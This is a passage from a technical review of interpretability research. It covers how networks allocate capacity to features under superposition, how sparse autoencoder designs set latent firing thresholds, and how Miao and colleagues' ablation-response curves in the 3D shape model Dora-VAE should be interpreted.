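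Other solutions can have lower loss when features are common. Shi and colleagues point to a comment by Tom McGrath, published with the original paper, that describes a "confused feature" solution in which both vectors point the same way. If the two features have equal loss weights and vectors of length 1/√2, each reading is the average of the two values. The expected loss is then p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the antipodal pair's p²/3 when p is above 4/7. The borders on the phase diagram therefore depend on which solutions the calculation includes.

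### Where importance does not settle the shares

In the squared network, a feature's capacity rises smoothly with its importance (its weight in the loss). Scherlis and colleagues trained both squared and ReLU networks, and found that in a large region of the ReLU network's phase diagram, a feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2 as its importance changed. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could still share dimensions with others when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other feature. This didn't happen with six features in five dimensions.

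This is probably because the ReLU networks arrange features in small groups, such as antipodal pairs, and the capacities within each group must add up to a whole number. Giving one feature in a pair a full dimension leaves no capacity for the other. When the two are rarely active together, sharing a dimension interferes little with the more important one.

Identical features can also get unequal shares of capacity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features in 30 dimensions, all equally frequent and equally weighted. The features' capacities clustered at fractions such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. For example, five features in three dimensions can split into a triangle, whose three features get 2/3 of a dimension each, and an antipodal pair, whose two features get 1/2 each. During training, features sometimes jumped from one fraction to another and swapped places. A capacity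 difference of 0.17, like the one between the triangle and the pair, is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters more.

A feature's share also depends on how often it is active. Elhage and colleagues started with five equal features arranged in a pentagon, each active on one input in twenty, and changed the frequency of one while keeping all five loss weights equal. The other four moved away from it when it was active more often and closer to it when it was active less often. At a low enough frequency, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two antipodal pairs. The marginal rule predicts this, because a feature's effect on the total loss depends on its frequency and strength as well as its loss weight.

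The form of the loss also affects how a network divides its capacity among features. Shi and colleagues review a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained networks with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. With squared error, the network handled half of the features well and dropped the rest. The spread of the errors was 0.999 of their mean, and it would be exactly 1 if half the features had no error and the other half had equal errors. When they raised the errors to a power between 2.5 and 8 instead of squaring them, the spread fell to between 0.028 and 0.046 of the mean. Higher powers give more weight to large errors, such as those from dropping a feature completely, relative to small ones.

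On the same task, a low loss is easy to mistake for successful sharing. Braun and colleagues (2025) had reported that a 50-neuron network did better than it would have by handling half the features perfectly and dropping the others. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended linear mixture of features in the training target, and found that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture.

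Memory adds another demand on the same dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe work by Sharma and colleagues (2026) on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. The networks had to reproduce each input after a delay, using a state with only two dimensions. The best solutions kept five features with no delay, three with a one-step delay, two with a two-step delay and one with longer delays. They tended to either keep a feature for the whole delay or drop it. These are selected solutions, and only about 8 to 54 per cent of the trained networks had the geometries that Sharma and colleagues analysed.

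For large language models, the evidence about allocation is much less direct. If a model stores nearly all its features with evenly spread vectors, their average squared overlap is 1 divided by the width, and Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss should then fall in proportion to 1 divided by the width too. Shi and colleagues report that Liu's group fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 to openly available language models, close to the predicted 1. This is consistent with many features sharing dimensions in the models' final layer, where Liu's group treated each token as a feature. They didn't measure the intermediate layers, and a matching exponent doesn't show which features get more room.

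### One division for the whole dataset

Training a toy model minimises the average loss over the whole dataset and produces a single matrix W, which the network applies to every input. Each feature's capacity is therefore the same for every input, however important the feature is to that input. The theory supports the claim that features that contribute more to the average loss tend to get more capacity, but not Miao and colleagues' further claim about Dora-VAE, that a network protects different features on different inputs.

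The two-feature network cannot adjust to which feature matters on a particular input. If A were unimportant on an input and B essential, the network would still subtract the same vectors from each other and make the same error in both readings. A deeper network could in principle detect which features matter on an input and correct their readings in a later layer. The toy models have no later layers, so they can't show whether deeper networks do this.

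A fixed division can still look as if it were chosen for each input. Elhage and colleagues trained a network on two sets of features, where the features within a set were always active together. The network stored more features than it had dimensions, but the vectors within each set were nearly perpendicular, so most of the overlap was between features from different sets. An input that activated only one set therefore caused little interference among the features present.

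### Training that stops too early

The optimality rule describes the best possible network, and training may not reach it. When Bal (2026) reproduced the phase diagram in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, one condition had 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension. Yet after 1,500 training steps, by Bal's measure, about 8 per cent of features shared dimensions when each was active on 5 per cent of inputs, and about 82 per cent did when each was active on 1 per cent. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero.

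Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly. An undertrained network may therefore give them less capacity because it hasn't finished learning them, which can be mistaken for a sign that they matter less.

Bal's results for more crowded networks need more care because the printed formula for capacity omits a factor of the vector's squared length. For example, when every feature is always active, Bal classes all 160 features in a 20-dimensional network as having a dimension each, but capacities in 20 dimensions can't add up to more than 20. Bal also describes a "diffuse sharing" regime for 160 features that are each active on 1 per cent of inputs, with a measured value of about 0.08 and an average squared length of about 1.40. Restoring the missing factor gives a capacity of about 0.11, close to the equal share of 20/160 = 0.125, so the regime looks like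 ordinary sharing among many features.

In another experiment, which doesn't depend on the formula, Bal trained a network to represent 32 features in 8 dimensions. Each feature was active on 5 per cent of inputs and had 0.9 times the loss weight of the one before. The trained network dropped exactly the 10 least important features, whose vectors shrank almost to zero, and represented the other 22 well. The cutoff was about a tenth of the highest loss weight.

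Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, had already shown that the loss can be a poor guide to how a network represents its features. They compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover them. The final losses were indistinguishable between the highest learning rate and low ones, but the neurons behaved differently. At the highest rate, 503 features each had exactly one neuron that responded only to that feature. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

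In an experiment where some features were much rarer than others, the number of neurons dedicated to a single feature kept rising long after the loss had levelled off. The network learned the rare features slowly, and they barely affected the loss. The experiment measured how features share neurons, not dimensions, but it shows that a flat loss curve doesn't mean a network has finished organising its rare features.

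### Adversarial training and the cost of sharing

Sharing dimensions causes little error in these models because rare features seldom collide, but an attacker can create collisions deliberately. An adversarial attack is a small change to an input that causes a large error. In a network with overlapping features, the change can combine many small overlaps into a large false reading. Elhage and colleagues limited the change to a tenth of the average input's length and found that vulnerability more than tripled as features began to share dimensions, closely following the number of features per dimension.

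Adversarial training, which uses such inputs, should therefore reduce the benefit of sharing. Elhage and colleagues found that this training did reduce superposition, but eliminating superposition took attacks as large as 80 per cent of the input vector's length.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested which of 100 features a network with 20 dimensions drops. When all the features were alike, adversarially trained networks dropped more of them than ordinary networks did. Elimadi then strengthened 30 features by multiplying their values by 6 and weakened the other 70 by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

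Elimadi concludes that adversarial training removes "non-robust" features, meaning those that a small change to the input can disrupt. But the weak features also mattered far less to the loss, since their values were 30 times smaller and losing one added about 900 times less squared error. By Elimadi's figures, an attack could also change the input by about 1, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. The experiment shows that adversarial training can raise the threshold for storing a feature, but it doesn't show whether features were removed for low robustness or low salience. Increasing the weak features' loss weights by a factor of 900 would help separate these explanations.

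Evidence from larger networks is mixed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) interpret results from an image classifier as showing less superposition in more robust models, but Shi and colleagues point out that this relies on an indirect measure, how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations. Bereska and colleagues instead count effective features, and that count sometimes rose under adversarial training. The two measures could give conflicting results even for the same network, because they track different quantities. Neither gives the capacity of individual features, which is needed to tell whether robust training reduces the capacity given to less important ones.

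## What sets the firing threshold of a latent

An autoencoder can miss a feature on some inputs even when the host model gives that feature plenty of capacity. For each latent, the encoder computes a number called the pre-activation, and the latent becomes active only if this number exceeds its firing threshold. Autoencoder designs differ in how they set the threshold and in whether latents share it.

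### The bias in a ReLU autoencoder

In the original design, a latent's pre-activation is the dot product of the model's activation with the latent's encoder direction, plus a bias. A ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so the bias determines the threshold. With a bias of −0.5, a latent becomes active when the dot product exceeds 0.5.

The bias also distorts how strongly an active latent fires. With the same bias of −0.5, a reading of 2 becomes 1.5 and a reading of 0.6 becomes 0.1. The encoder can compensate by scaling its readings up, as the toy networks of Cowsik and colleagues did, but a single multiplier corrects the distortion exactly at only one strength.

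The L1 penalty also distorts a latent's activations. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single feature with strength 1 and a penalty coefficient of 1, where the loss is lowest when the latent's activation is 1/2. More generally, for a reading a, an activation f and a coefficient λ, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. If decoder directions have length 1 and don't overlap, the best ReLU latent therefore has a threshold of λ/2, and whenever it fires, its activation is λ/2 too low. A higher penalty removes more false activations but makes all the correct ones less accurate.

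A gated autoencoder computes two numbers for each latent, one to decide whether it is active and the other to set its value, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. In language models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as ReLU autoencoders to reconstruct activations comparably well. Scaling up a ReLU autoencoder's latent values after training did not close the gap, because the penalty also affects which directions the autoencoder learns.

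### Cut-offs that depend on other latents

In a TopK autoencoder, a latent's firing threshold depends on what else the input contains, because the autoencoder keeps only the k largest pre-activations. If k is eight, a latent with a pre-activation of 0.8 is inactive on an input where the eighth-largest pre-activation is 0.9, but active on an input where fewer than eight other latents exceed 0.8.

The cut-off can also fall between nearly identical values. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a TopK autoencoder on a one-layer language model, with 256 of its 2,048 latents active on each token. With activations scaled to a standard size, the median gap between the weakest latent it kept and the strongest one it dropped was 0.0001. They also trained autoencoders that added random noise to the latents' values before choosing the largest. When these processed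 the same token twice, only 7.5 to 29 per cent of the latents chosen in either pass were chosen in both, compared with 6.7 per cent for random choices. One in eight is an unusually large share of latents to keep, and the gaps are probably larger in sparser autoencoders.

A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of eight active latents per input keeps the 8,000 largest values from a batch of 1,000 inputs, so one cut-off applies to every latent on every input in the batch. After training, the autoencoder also has to work on single inputs, so *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) applies a constant threshold chosen to keep the average number of active latents the same.

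The resulting threshold is the same for all latents, but their biases can still differ. With a shared threshold of 1 and a bias of −0.2, a latent fires only when its reading is above 1.2, and the strength it outputs is then 0.2 too low.

Replacing a varying cut-off with a fixed one after training usually reduces reconstruction quality only slightly. For a TopK autoencoder with 64 active latents, *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* reports that the share of variance explained fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed cut-off worked as well as TopK only when it left no more latents active than in training. This difference disappeared when they trained the autoencoder for several values of k at once.

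### A learned threshold for each latent

In a JumpReLU autoencoder, each latent has a learned threshold that can exclude weak readings without shrinking strong ones. A gated autoencoder is mathematically equivalent if its two parts read along the same direction, although it is trained with a different loss. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU, as does *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) for the Qwen3 models.

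The training loss adds a fixed charge λ for every active latent to the squared reconstruction error:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active latents})$$

Ordinary gradient descent would never move the threshold, because the slope of this loss with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere. If a latent's pre-activation on some input is 0.7, moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 changes neither the latent's value nor the penalty. The loss on that input jumps when the threshold passes 0.7 and is otherwise flat.

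In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by using the average loss over all inputs, which changes smoothly. Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 switches the latent off on every input whose pre-activation lies between those values. Each of these inputs saves λ but may have a larger reconstruction error. For latent i, with pre-activation π_i, threshold θ_i and decoder direction d_i, the slope of the average loss is

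$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\; p_i(\theta_i)$$

The first term in the brackets is the average increase in reconstruction error from switching the latent off at its threshold. The factor p_i(θ_i) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which determines how many inputs a small change in the threshold affects.

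To estimate this slope, they use the inputs in each batch whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold. They average the bracketed quantity over the batch, counting inputs outside the window as zero, and divide by the width of the window. A window that is too narrow contains few inputs and gives a noisy estimate, while one that is too wide includes inputs too far from the threshold to be informative. They chose a width of 0.001, after scaling activations to a mean squared length of 1. The shape of the weighting inside the window made little difference. In this method, the penalty λ affects only the thresholds, and the other parameters train on reconstruction error alone.

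Training can stop moving a threshold for two reasons. Switching the latent off may increase the error by λ, which is the condition for an optimum. Or so few pre-activations may lie near the threshold that the slope is close to zero whatever the bracket contains. If a latent's pre-activations fall into two well-separated groups, one for noise and one for the feature, its threshold can therefore be almost anywhere in the gap, and the exact position barely affects which inputs activate the latent.

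Training also provides little information about where a rare latent's threshold should be. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 100,000, its active values are spread evenly over a range of 0.3, and its threshold has already risen above the noise. Its pre-activation then falls inside the window on about one token in 30 million. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on 8 billion tokens, so only about 270 tokens would affect this threshold over roughly two million training steps.

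They also describe a version that replaces the fixed penalty with one for missing a target L0. Anthropic later published another way of training JumpReLU autoencoders. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used it on synthetic data, L0 tended to settle near the true number of active features across a range of penalties, though less consistently than with an L1 penalty. When Baker and Li added random noise to the latents' values, JumpReLU autoencoders no longer held their target L0.

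### When every latent has the same threshold

The optimum is easiest to find when decoder directions have length 1 and don't overlap, and each pre-activation equals the activation's extent along the latent's direction. If a latent with pre-activation a stays inactive, it leaves a squared error of a². If it becomes active, it removes that error and adds a charge of λ. The loss is lower with the latent active when a² exceeds λ, so the best threshold is

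$$\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$$

The slope formula gives the same answer if a latent exactly at its threshold counts as half active. The remaining error along the latent's direction is then θ/2, so the first term in the brackets is 2θ × θ/2 = θ². Setting this equal to λ gives θ = √λ. Counting the latent as fully inactive would wrongly give θ = √(λ/2).

With λ = 0.01, every latent has a threshold of 0.1, however salient its feature is. The threshold is the same whether the latent is active on half of all inputs or one in a million, and whether its feature is usually strong or weak. The feature's loss weight in the host and its impact on the host's output don't affect the threshold either, because they don't appear in the autoencoder's loss.

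Overlap changes this because other latents may already account for part of a reading. If they account for an average of δ when the latent is at its threshold, activating it would add that part to the reconstruction twice. The best threshold becomes

$$\theta = \delta + \sqrt{\delta^2 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.16. If interference instead lowers the reading by 0.05 on average, the threshold falls to 0.06. Latents that receive different amounts of interference can therefore have different thresholds.

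### How frequency raises a threshold

Signal detection theory gives a simple rule for separating a feature from noise. Suppose a feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, always with strength m, and that interference adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the reading. To make as few mistakes as possible, a detector should report the feature when the reading makes it more likely to be present than absent. This happens above

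$$t = \frac{m}{2} + \frac{s^2}{m}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The first term is halfway between the average readings with and without the feature. The second raises the threshold for rare features. With m = 1 and s = 0.2, the threshold is 0.50 when p = 0.5, 0.68 when p = 0.01 and 0.87 when p = 0.0001. If the detector kept the threshold at 0.50 for the rarest of these features, noise alone would exceed it on about 0.6 per cent of inputs, producing about 62 false positives for every input that contained the feature.

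Frequency affects the threshold more when there is more noise. For a feature of strength 1 that is present on 1 per cent of inputs, the noise from 49 other active features in 2,304 dimensions gives a threshold of 0.60. With 7 other active features in 64 dimensions, roughly the conditions in Dora-VAE, the threshold is 1.00, so a detector would miss the feature half the time. To apply that threshold, a ReLU autoencoder would need a bias of −1.00, which would reduce a noise-free reading of the feature to zero.

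Weak features have a similar problem. With s = 0.2 and p = 0.01, a feature of strength 0.5 has a threshold of 0.62. The threshold is higher than the feature's strength, so a detector would find the feature on only about 28 per cent of the inputs that contain it.

An autoencoder doesn't minimise the number of mistakes. Its loss depends on the size of the reconstruction error and on λ, so a false activation with a small value costs less than one with a large value. It also matters whether other latents reproduce the interference. If they do, and q is the probability that the feature is present when the reading equals θ, the best threshold satisfies

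$$\theta^2 + \lambda = 2\theta m q$$

If no other latent reproduces the interference, it is simply part of the activation that the autoencoder has to reconstruct. Activating the latent then reduces the error whether or not the feature is present, and the threshold returns to √λ. For m = 1, s = 0.2 and λ = 0.01, the thresholds are:

| Inputs with the feature | Detection rule | Autoencoder, others reproduce the interference | Autoencoder, none do |
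|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The autoencoder's thresholds in the third column are slightly lower than the detector's. In the first row, for example, a false activation at 0.45 adds about 0.20 to the squared error, while a correct one reduces it by about 0.70. With a threshold of 0.10, as in the last column, the latent would be active on about 31 per cent of inputs that don't contain the feature. Real autoencoders reproduce only some of the interference, so frequency should affect their thresholds less than the detection rule implies.

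### Separate populations of latents

These formulas turn a smooth range of features into a smooth range of thresholds. Under the detection rule with m = 1 and s = 0.2, each tenfold drop in the frequency of a rare feature raises the threshold by about 0.09. If the logarithms of the frequencies form a single bell curve, the thresholds do too. Two separate groups of thresholds would require either two populations of latents that differ in frequency, strength or interference, or something in the training that divides the latents.

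Dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens, are the best candidate for a separate population. Sun and colleagues tested whether these latents come from the host model or from the autoencoder's training. They removed the subspace spanned by an autoencoder's dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents. The host's activations therefore contain directions that lead autoencoders to learn dense latents.

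Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the autoencoder uses two latents to represent one line. Some follow a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, a quantity that varies continuously and is never really absent. The detection rule doesn't suit such features because it assumes a feature is either present or absent. The reconstruction rule still applies, and it gives a threshold near √λ if the latents overlap little with others. Dense latents could then have lower thresholds than rare latents that must exclude a lot of interference.

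Dense latents don't necessarily have a large effect on which token the model predicts. In one late layer of Gemma 2 2B, about 40 per cent of them read partly from directions that have little direct influence on that choice. Some of these directions instead affect how certain the model's predictions are. When Sun and colleagues removed one such pair, the predictions became more certain.

The autoencoder's design also affects whether the latents form separate populations. *Jumping Ahead*, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, compared how often latents were active in three designs with an L0 of about 70. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had a small separate peak of latents that were active very often. Gated autoencoders lacked this peak but had more latents active on between 1 and 10 per cent of tokens. The peak contains so few latents that it is visible in the histograms only because the vertical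 axis is logarithmic, and these latents would be easy to miss in a histogram of thresholds.

Baker and Li found a much larger division in their TopK autoencoder. About 75 per cent of its latents were active on less than 1.25 per cent of tokens. Since TopK fixed the average at 12.5 per cent, the other quarter must have been active on about half of all tokens on average. When they added a penalty on the squares of the latents' values, the division disappeared and most latents were active about equally often, but the share of variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.846. Both autoencoders read the same host model, so two populations of latents do not by themselves show that the host has two populations of features.

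### Groups set in advance

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) divide an autoencoder's latents into groups and give each group a target for how often its latents may be active. Their method, group bias adaptation, adjusts each latent's bias directly instead of using a sparsity penalty.

Their theoretical analysis shows how a latent's bias, b, controls how often it is active. If the latent's readings are approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the share of inputs that activate it is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds −b. A bias of −1.28 makes the latent active on 10 per cent of inputs, and a bias of −3.09 makes it active on 0.1 per cent.

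In the main experiments, autoencoders with about 66,000 latents read activations from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The latents were divided into ten equal groups, whose target firing rates fell in equal ratios from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Every 50 training steps, the method lowered the bias of any latent that was active more often than its target and raised the bias of any latent active on fewer than one input in a million. It left other biases unchanged, so each target acted as a ceiling. Biases also had to stay between −1 and 0, and the lower limit allowed a few latents to exceed their ceilings and represent very frequent features.

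Ten groups gave lower reconstruction error than a single group at the same sparsity, and about the same error as TopK. Chen and colleagues also used synthetic data in which half of the features were rarer than the others. With one group, the autoencoder recovered sharply fewer features once the rare ones were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones. With several groups, it still recovered a substantial share of the rare features when they were less than a tenth as frequent. Grouping had no clear advantage when the features differed in strength rather than frequency.

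These results suggest that one target frequency is a poor fit for features whose frequencies vary widely, but not that the features form groups. Chen and colleagues' theory also predicts only a loose match between a latent's target and the frequency of the feature it learns. A latent can learn a feature of frequency f if the latent's target lies between f and roughly √f. For a feature present on one input in 10,000, that range runs from 0.01 to 1 per cent and includes five of the ten targets.

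### Learned thresholds

No known paper includes a histogram of learned thresholds or encoder biases, so there is no direct evidence that either forms separate groups. The histograms in *Jumping Ahead* show how often latents are active. Chen and colleagues plot their latents' frequencies, maximum values and consistency across training runs, but not their biases. Miao and colleagues found two groups of transition points, but these describe how a host model responds to removing a feature, so they don't show how thresholds or biases are distributed.

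The public Gemma Scope autoencoders include a learned threshold for every latent, so researchers could plot the distribution of thresholds. They would first need to multiply each threshold by the length of the latent's decoder direction, because doubling that length halves the best threshold without changing which inputs activate the latent. They would also need to compare thresholds among latents of similar frequency and repeat the training from different starting thresholds. Any groups of thresholds that moved with the starting value would come from the training method, while groups that stayed in place would be better evidence of separate populations.

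## How a model's output responds as one feature is removed

Ablation-response curves give more direct evidence of how the host model uses features than firing thresholds do, since the thresholds determine only which latents the autoencoder activates. Miao and colleagues measured 848,000 of these curves in Dora-VAE and derived their two groups of transition points from them.

### The model and the autoencoder

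Dora-VAE compresses shapes into a form that generative models can work with. The network starts from points sampled on a shape's surface. In *Dora*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made it sample sharp edges more heavily because uniform sampling loses fine detail. The network then picks 4,096 of these points, spread widely over the shape, and computes a vector for each, also using information from the other points. For each of a vector's 64 entries, the encoder produces a mean and a spread, and the network draws a random value from the distribution they define. The decoder takes all 4,096 vectors and predicts which parts of space the shape fills.

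Each vector belongs to a point on the shape, so researchers can color the points by a latent's value to see where that latent is active, which is much harder to do with text.

Miao and colleagues encoded about 53,000 objects from Objaverse-XL, a large collection of 3D models, into 217 million vectors. They trained their main autoencoder, which uses BatchTopK, on these vectors for ten passes, with new random draws each time. On average, eight of its 512 latents are active on each vector, so each latent is active on an average of 64 of a shape's 4,096 vectors.

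### Removing a feature by degrees

To remove a fraction t of the feature that latent j represents, they changed every vector z_i of the shape:

$$z_i' = z_i - t\,a_{ij}\,d_j$$

Here a_ij is the latent's value on that vector and d_j is its decoder direction. Vectors on which the latent is inactive don't change. The subtraction starts from Dora-VAE's vector, not the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, so anything the autoencoder failed to capture is preserved. This precaution is sensible because the main autoencoder's relative reconstruction error was about 0.36.

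For each object, they chose 16 latents at random, favoring those that were active on more of its vectors. They raised t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, decoded the altered vectors at each step and recorded the mean squared error of the rebuilt shape, E(t). The impact of the removal is E(1) − E(0). To compare removals of different sizes, they rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1:

$$N(t) = \frac{E(t) - E(0)}{E(1) - E(0)}$$

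The transition point is the value of t at which N(t) reaches 0.5. An invented example shows how the quantities fit together:

| Fraction removed, t | Error, E(t) | Normalized error, N(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.012 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 | 0.023 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.028 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.034 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.049 | 0.98 |
| 1.00 | 0.050 | 1 |

The impact is 0.040. The normalized error passes 0.5 between t = 0.40 and t = 0.45, and linear interpolation puts the transition point at about 0.42. The steepest step is also between these two rows. Removing the first fifth of the feature causes 5 per cent of the damage, and removing the last fifth causes even less.

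Normalizing hides the size of the damage. If the error rose only from 0.0100 to 0.0104, the curve could have exactly the same shape and transition point, even though the impact would be a hundred times smaller. A stray change of 0.0001 in the error moves the first curve by 0.0025 and the second by 0.25, so transition points are less reliable when the impact is low.

The transition point is also relative to the feature's own strength. Suppose the decoder treats a feature as present whenever its presence is above some level c. If the presence starts at α, the output changes when (1 − t)α falls to c, which gives

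$$t^* = 1 - \frac{c}{\alpha}$$

With c = 1, a starting presence of 1.25 gives a transition point of 0.2, 2 gives 0.5, and 4 gives 0.75. The decoder is equally sensitive in all three cases, so the transition points differ only because the starting presence differs.

### Bands of position

Most of the latents that Miao and colleagues examined respond to position along a single axis. Each of these is active for points inside a band of space and inactive outside it, whereas one would expect a network to store position as three continuous numbers, with perhaps a few more for precision. Some latents cover several bands along the same axis, which resembles how a binary number represents a quantity with several on-off digits. Other latents respond to edges or to smooth surfaces facing a particular way, and Miao and colleagues couldn't interpret some of the latents.

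Removing a latent changes the rebuilt shape, so the latents do more than record correlations between neighboring points. Latent 313 is active mainly at the positive end of the z-axis. As Miao and colleagues removed it, the parts of the shape there disappeared and similar parts appeared nearer the center. The new parts appeared at their final position rather than sliding into it, and more of them appeared as t increased.

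Another test replaced latent 363 with an equal amount of latent 426, which represents a different region along the y-axis. A cobblestone path moved up to the new region and kept its form.

The response also depends on the surroundings. When a removal displaced the corner of a bench, the corner merged with the part of the bench where it landed. By contrast, points at the edges of a tree and a bush prevented displaced shapes from appearing there. Part of a bush remained after some of its vectors were removed, an example of the redundancy mentioned earlier.

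It is less certain that Dora-VAE itself stores position in an on-off form. If it stored position as a smooth curve through its 64 dimensions, each SAE latent might capture only one stretch of the curve, and the stretches would look like bands. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes latents dividing curved structures in this way.

The lack of sliding doesn't rule this out, because removing a latent moves the vector in a straight line, which would take it off such a curve rather than along it to a neighboring position. The repeated bands might also come partly from the input, because Dora-VAE receives its points in a positional encoding, which usually consists of waves that repeat along each axis.

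Miao and colleagues tested whether retraining gives similar latents. For each setting, they trained ten autoencoders on different subsets of the data, aligned their directions with one another and measured the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). With eight active latents, the average was 0.42 for autoencoders with 256 latents, 0.30 for 512 and 0.21 for 1,024. They suspect the similarity falls because more latents allow more ways of dividing an axis into bands.

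Chance may be a simpler explanation for the reported scores. If the alignment only rotated one set of directions onto another, without first pairing corresponding latents, two sets of n unrelated random directions in 64 dimensions would have an average similarity of about 6.8/√n. This gives 0.42, 0.30 and 0.21 for the three sizes, which match the reported scores. In that case, the scores can't be used to tell whether a latent such as 313 would reappear in a second autoencoder.

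### S-shaped curves

Most ablation-response curves are roughly S-shaped. The error rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Miao and colleagues sorted the curves by impact and found four signs that the jump is sharper when the impact is higher:

- Between t = 0.05 and t = 0.95, the normalized errors cluster more closely around 0 and 1, with fewer values in between.
- The steepest step of a curve stands out more from the other steps in its group.
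- The flattest step usually falls near the beginning or the end of the curve.
- Most steps are flatter and a few are much steeper.

These signs overlap because the 20 steps of a normalized curve always add up to 1. The average step is therefore 0.05, and a very steep step in one place requires flatter ones elsewhere.

The slow start alone is weak evidence of a threshold. If the decoder's output changed in proportion to the fraction removed, t, and the reconstruction was nearly perfect beforehand, the squared error would grow as t². Removing the first fifth of the feature would then cause only 4 per cent of the damage, even though the decoder had no threshold. This curve reaches half its height at t = 0.71 and is steepest at the end. The flattening at the end is more informative, because squaring a proportional response can't produce it. A transition point near 0.5 also means the response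 is leveling off well before the feature is completely removed.

Each curve combines the effects on all of the shape's vectors where the latent is active. If the decoder lost the feature at very different fractions on different vectors, the combined curve would rise gradually even if each individual response were abrupt. A sharp combined curve therefore means that most of the damage happens at similar fractions across the shape. But a gradual curve at low impact could come from gradual responses or from abrupt ones at different fractions.

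### Where the two groups appear

Miao and colleagues found two peaks in the distribution of transition points across all the removals, and also in the distribution of the points where each curve was steepest. When they divided the removals by impact, they found that the two peaks, roughly symmetric about t = 0.5, came from the low-impact removals, while the high-impact removals had a single central peak.

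Within a single latent, high-impact removals still had a peak near the center. Low-impact removals also had a single peak, but it was off-center, before 0.5 for some latents and after it for others. The two groups therefore appear only when the low-impact removals of many latents are pooled, and they don't show that a given feature has two kinds of transition.

Suppose one latent's low-impact transition points average 0.3 and another's average 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.08. Each latent's distribution has a single peak, but pooling equal numbers of points from the two gives peaks at 0.3 and 0.7 with very little between them. If the standard deviation were above 0.2, the pooled distribution would have only one peak, because two equal bell curves merge when their centers are less than two standard deviations apart.

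Pooling doesn't always produce two peaks, however. If the latents' individual averages were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the pooled distribution would be one broad hump. Two peaks appear only when the averages cluster on either side of the center, with few in the middle.

A few dozen heavily sampled latents could determine where the peaks gather, because the sampling favored latents that are active on many vectors. Only 150 of the 512 latents were removed 500 or more times, and the 91 removed at least 3,000 times account for more than half of the 848,000 removals.

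Miao and colleagues present the distributions as smoothed curves and don't report a statistical test of the number of peaks. Counting each latent once, by its average low-impact transition point, would show whether the latents divide into an early and a late group.

The paper attributes the off-center peaks to Dora-VAE moving interference onto low-impact features. It separately uses the training gradients to explain why features become on-off and why high-impact transitions are central.

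### The gradient account

Training adjusts a network's parameters according to the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter affects the loss. If an activation is a sum of presences times directions, the product rule of calculus splits its response to the encoder's parameters θ into two terms for each feature:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta} = \sum_j \left( \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial \theta}\, e_j + \alpha_j\, \frac{\partial e_j}{\partial \theta} \right)$$

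The first term changes the feature's presence, and the second changes its direction, which Miao and colleagues call its identity because the direction determines what information the feature carries.

The presence α_j multiplies the second term. If a feature has a presence of 2 at one position and 0.2 at another, the first position affects the feature's direction ten times as strongly, other things being equal. At the second position, features with higher presences receive most of the adjustment.

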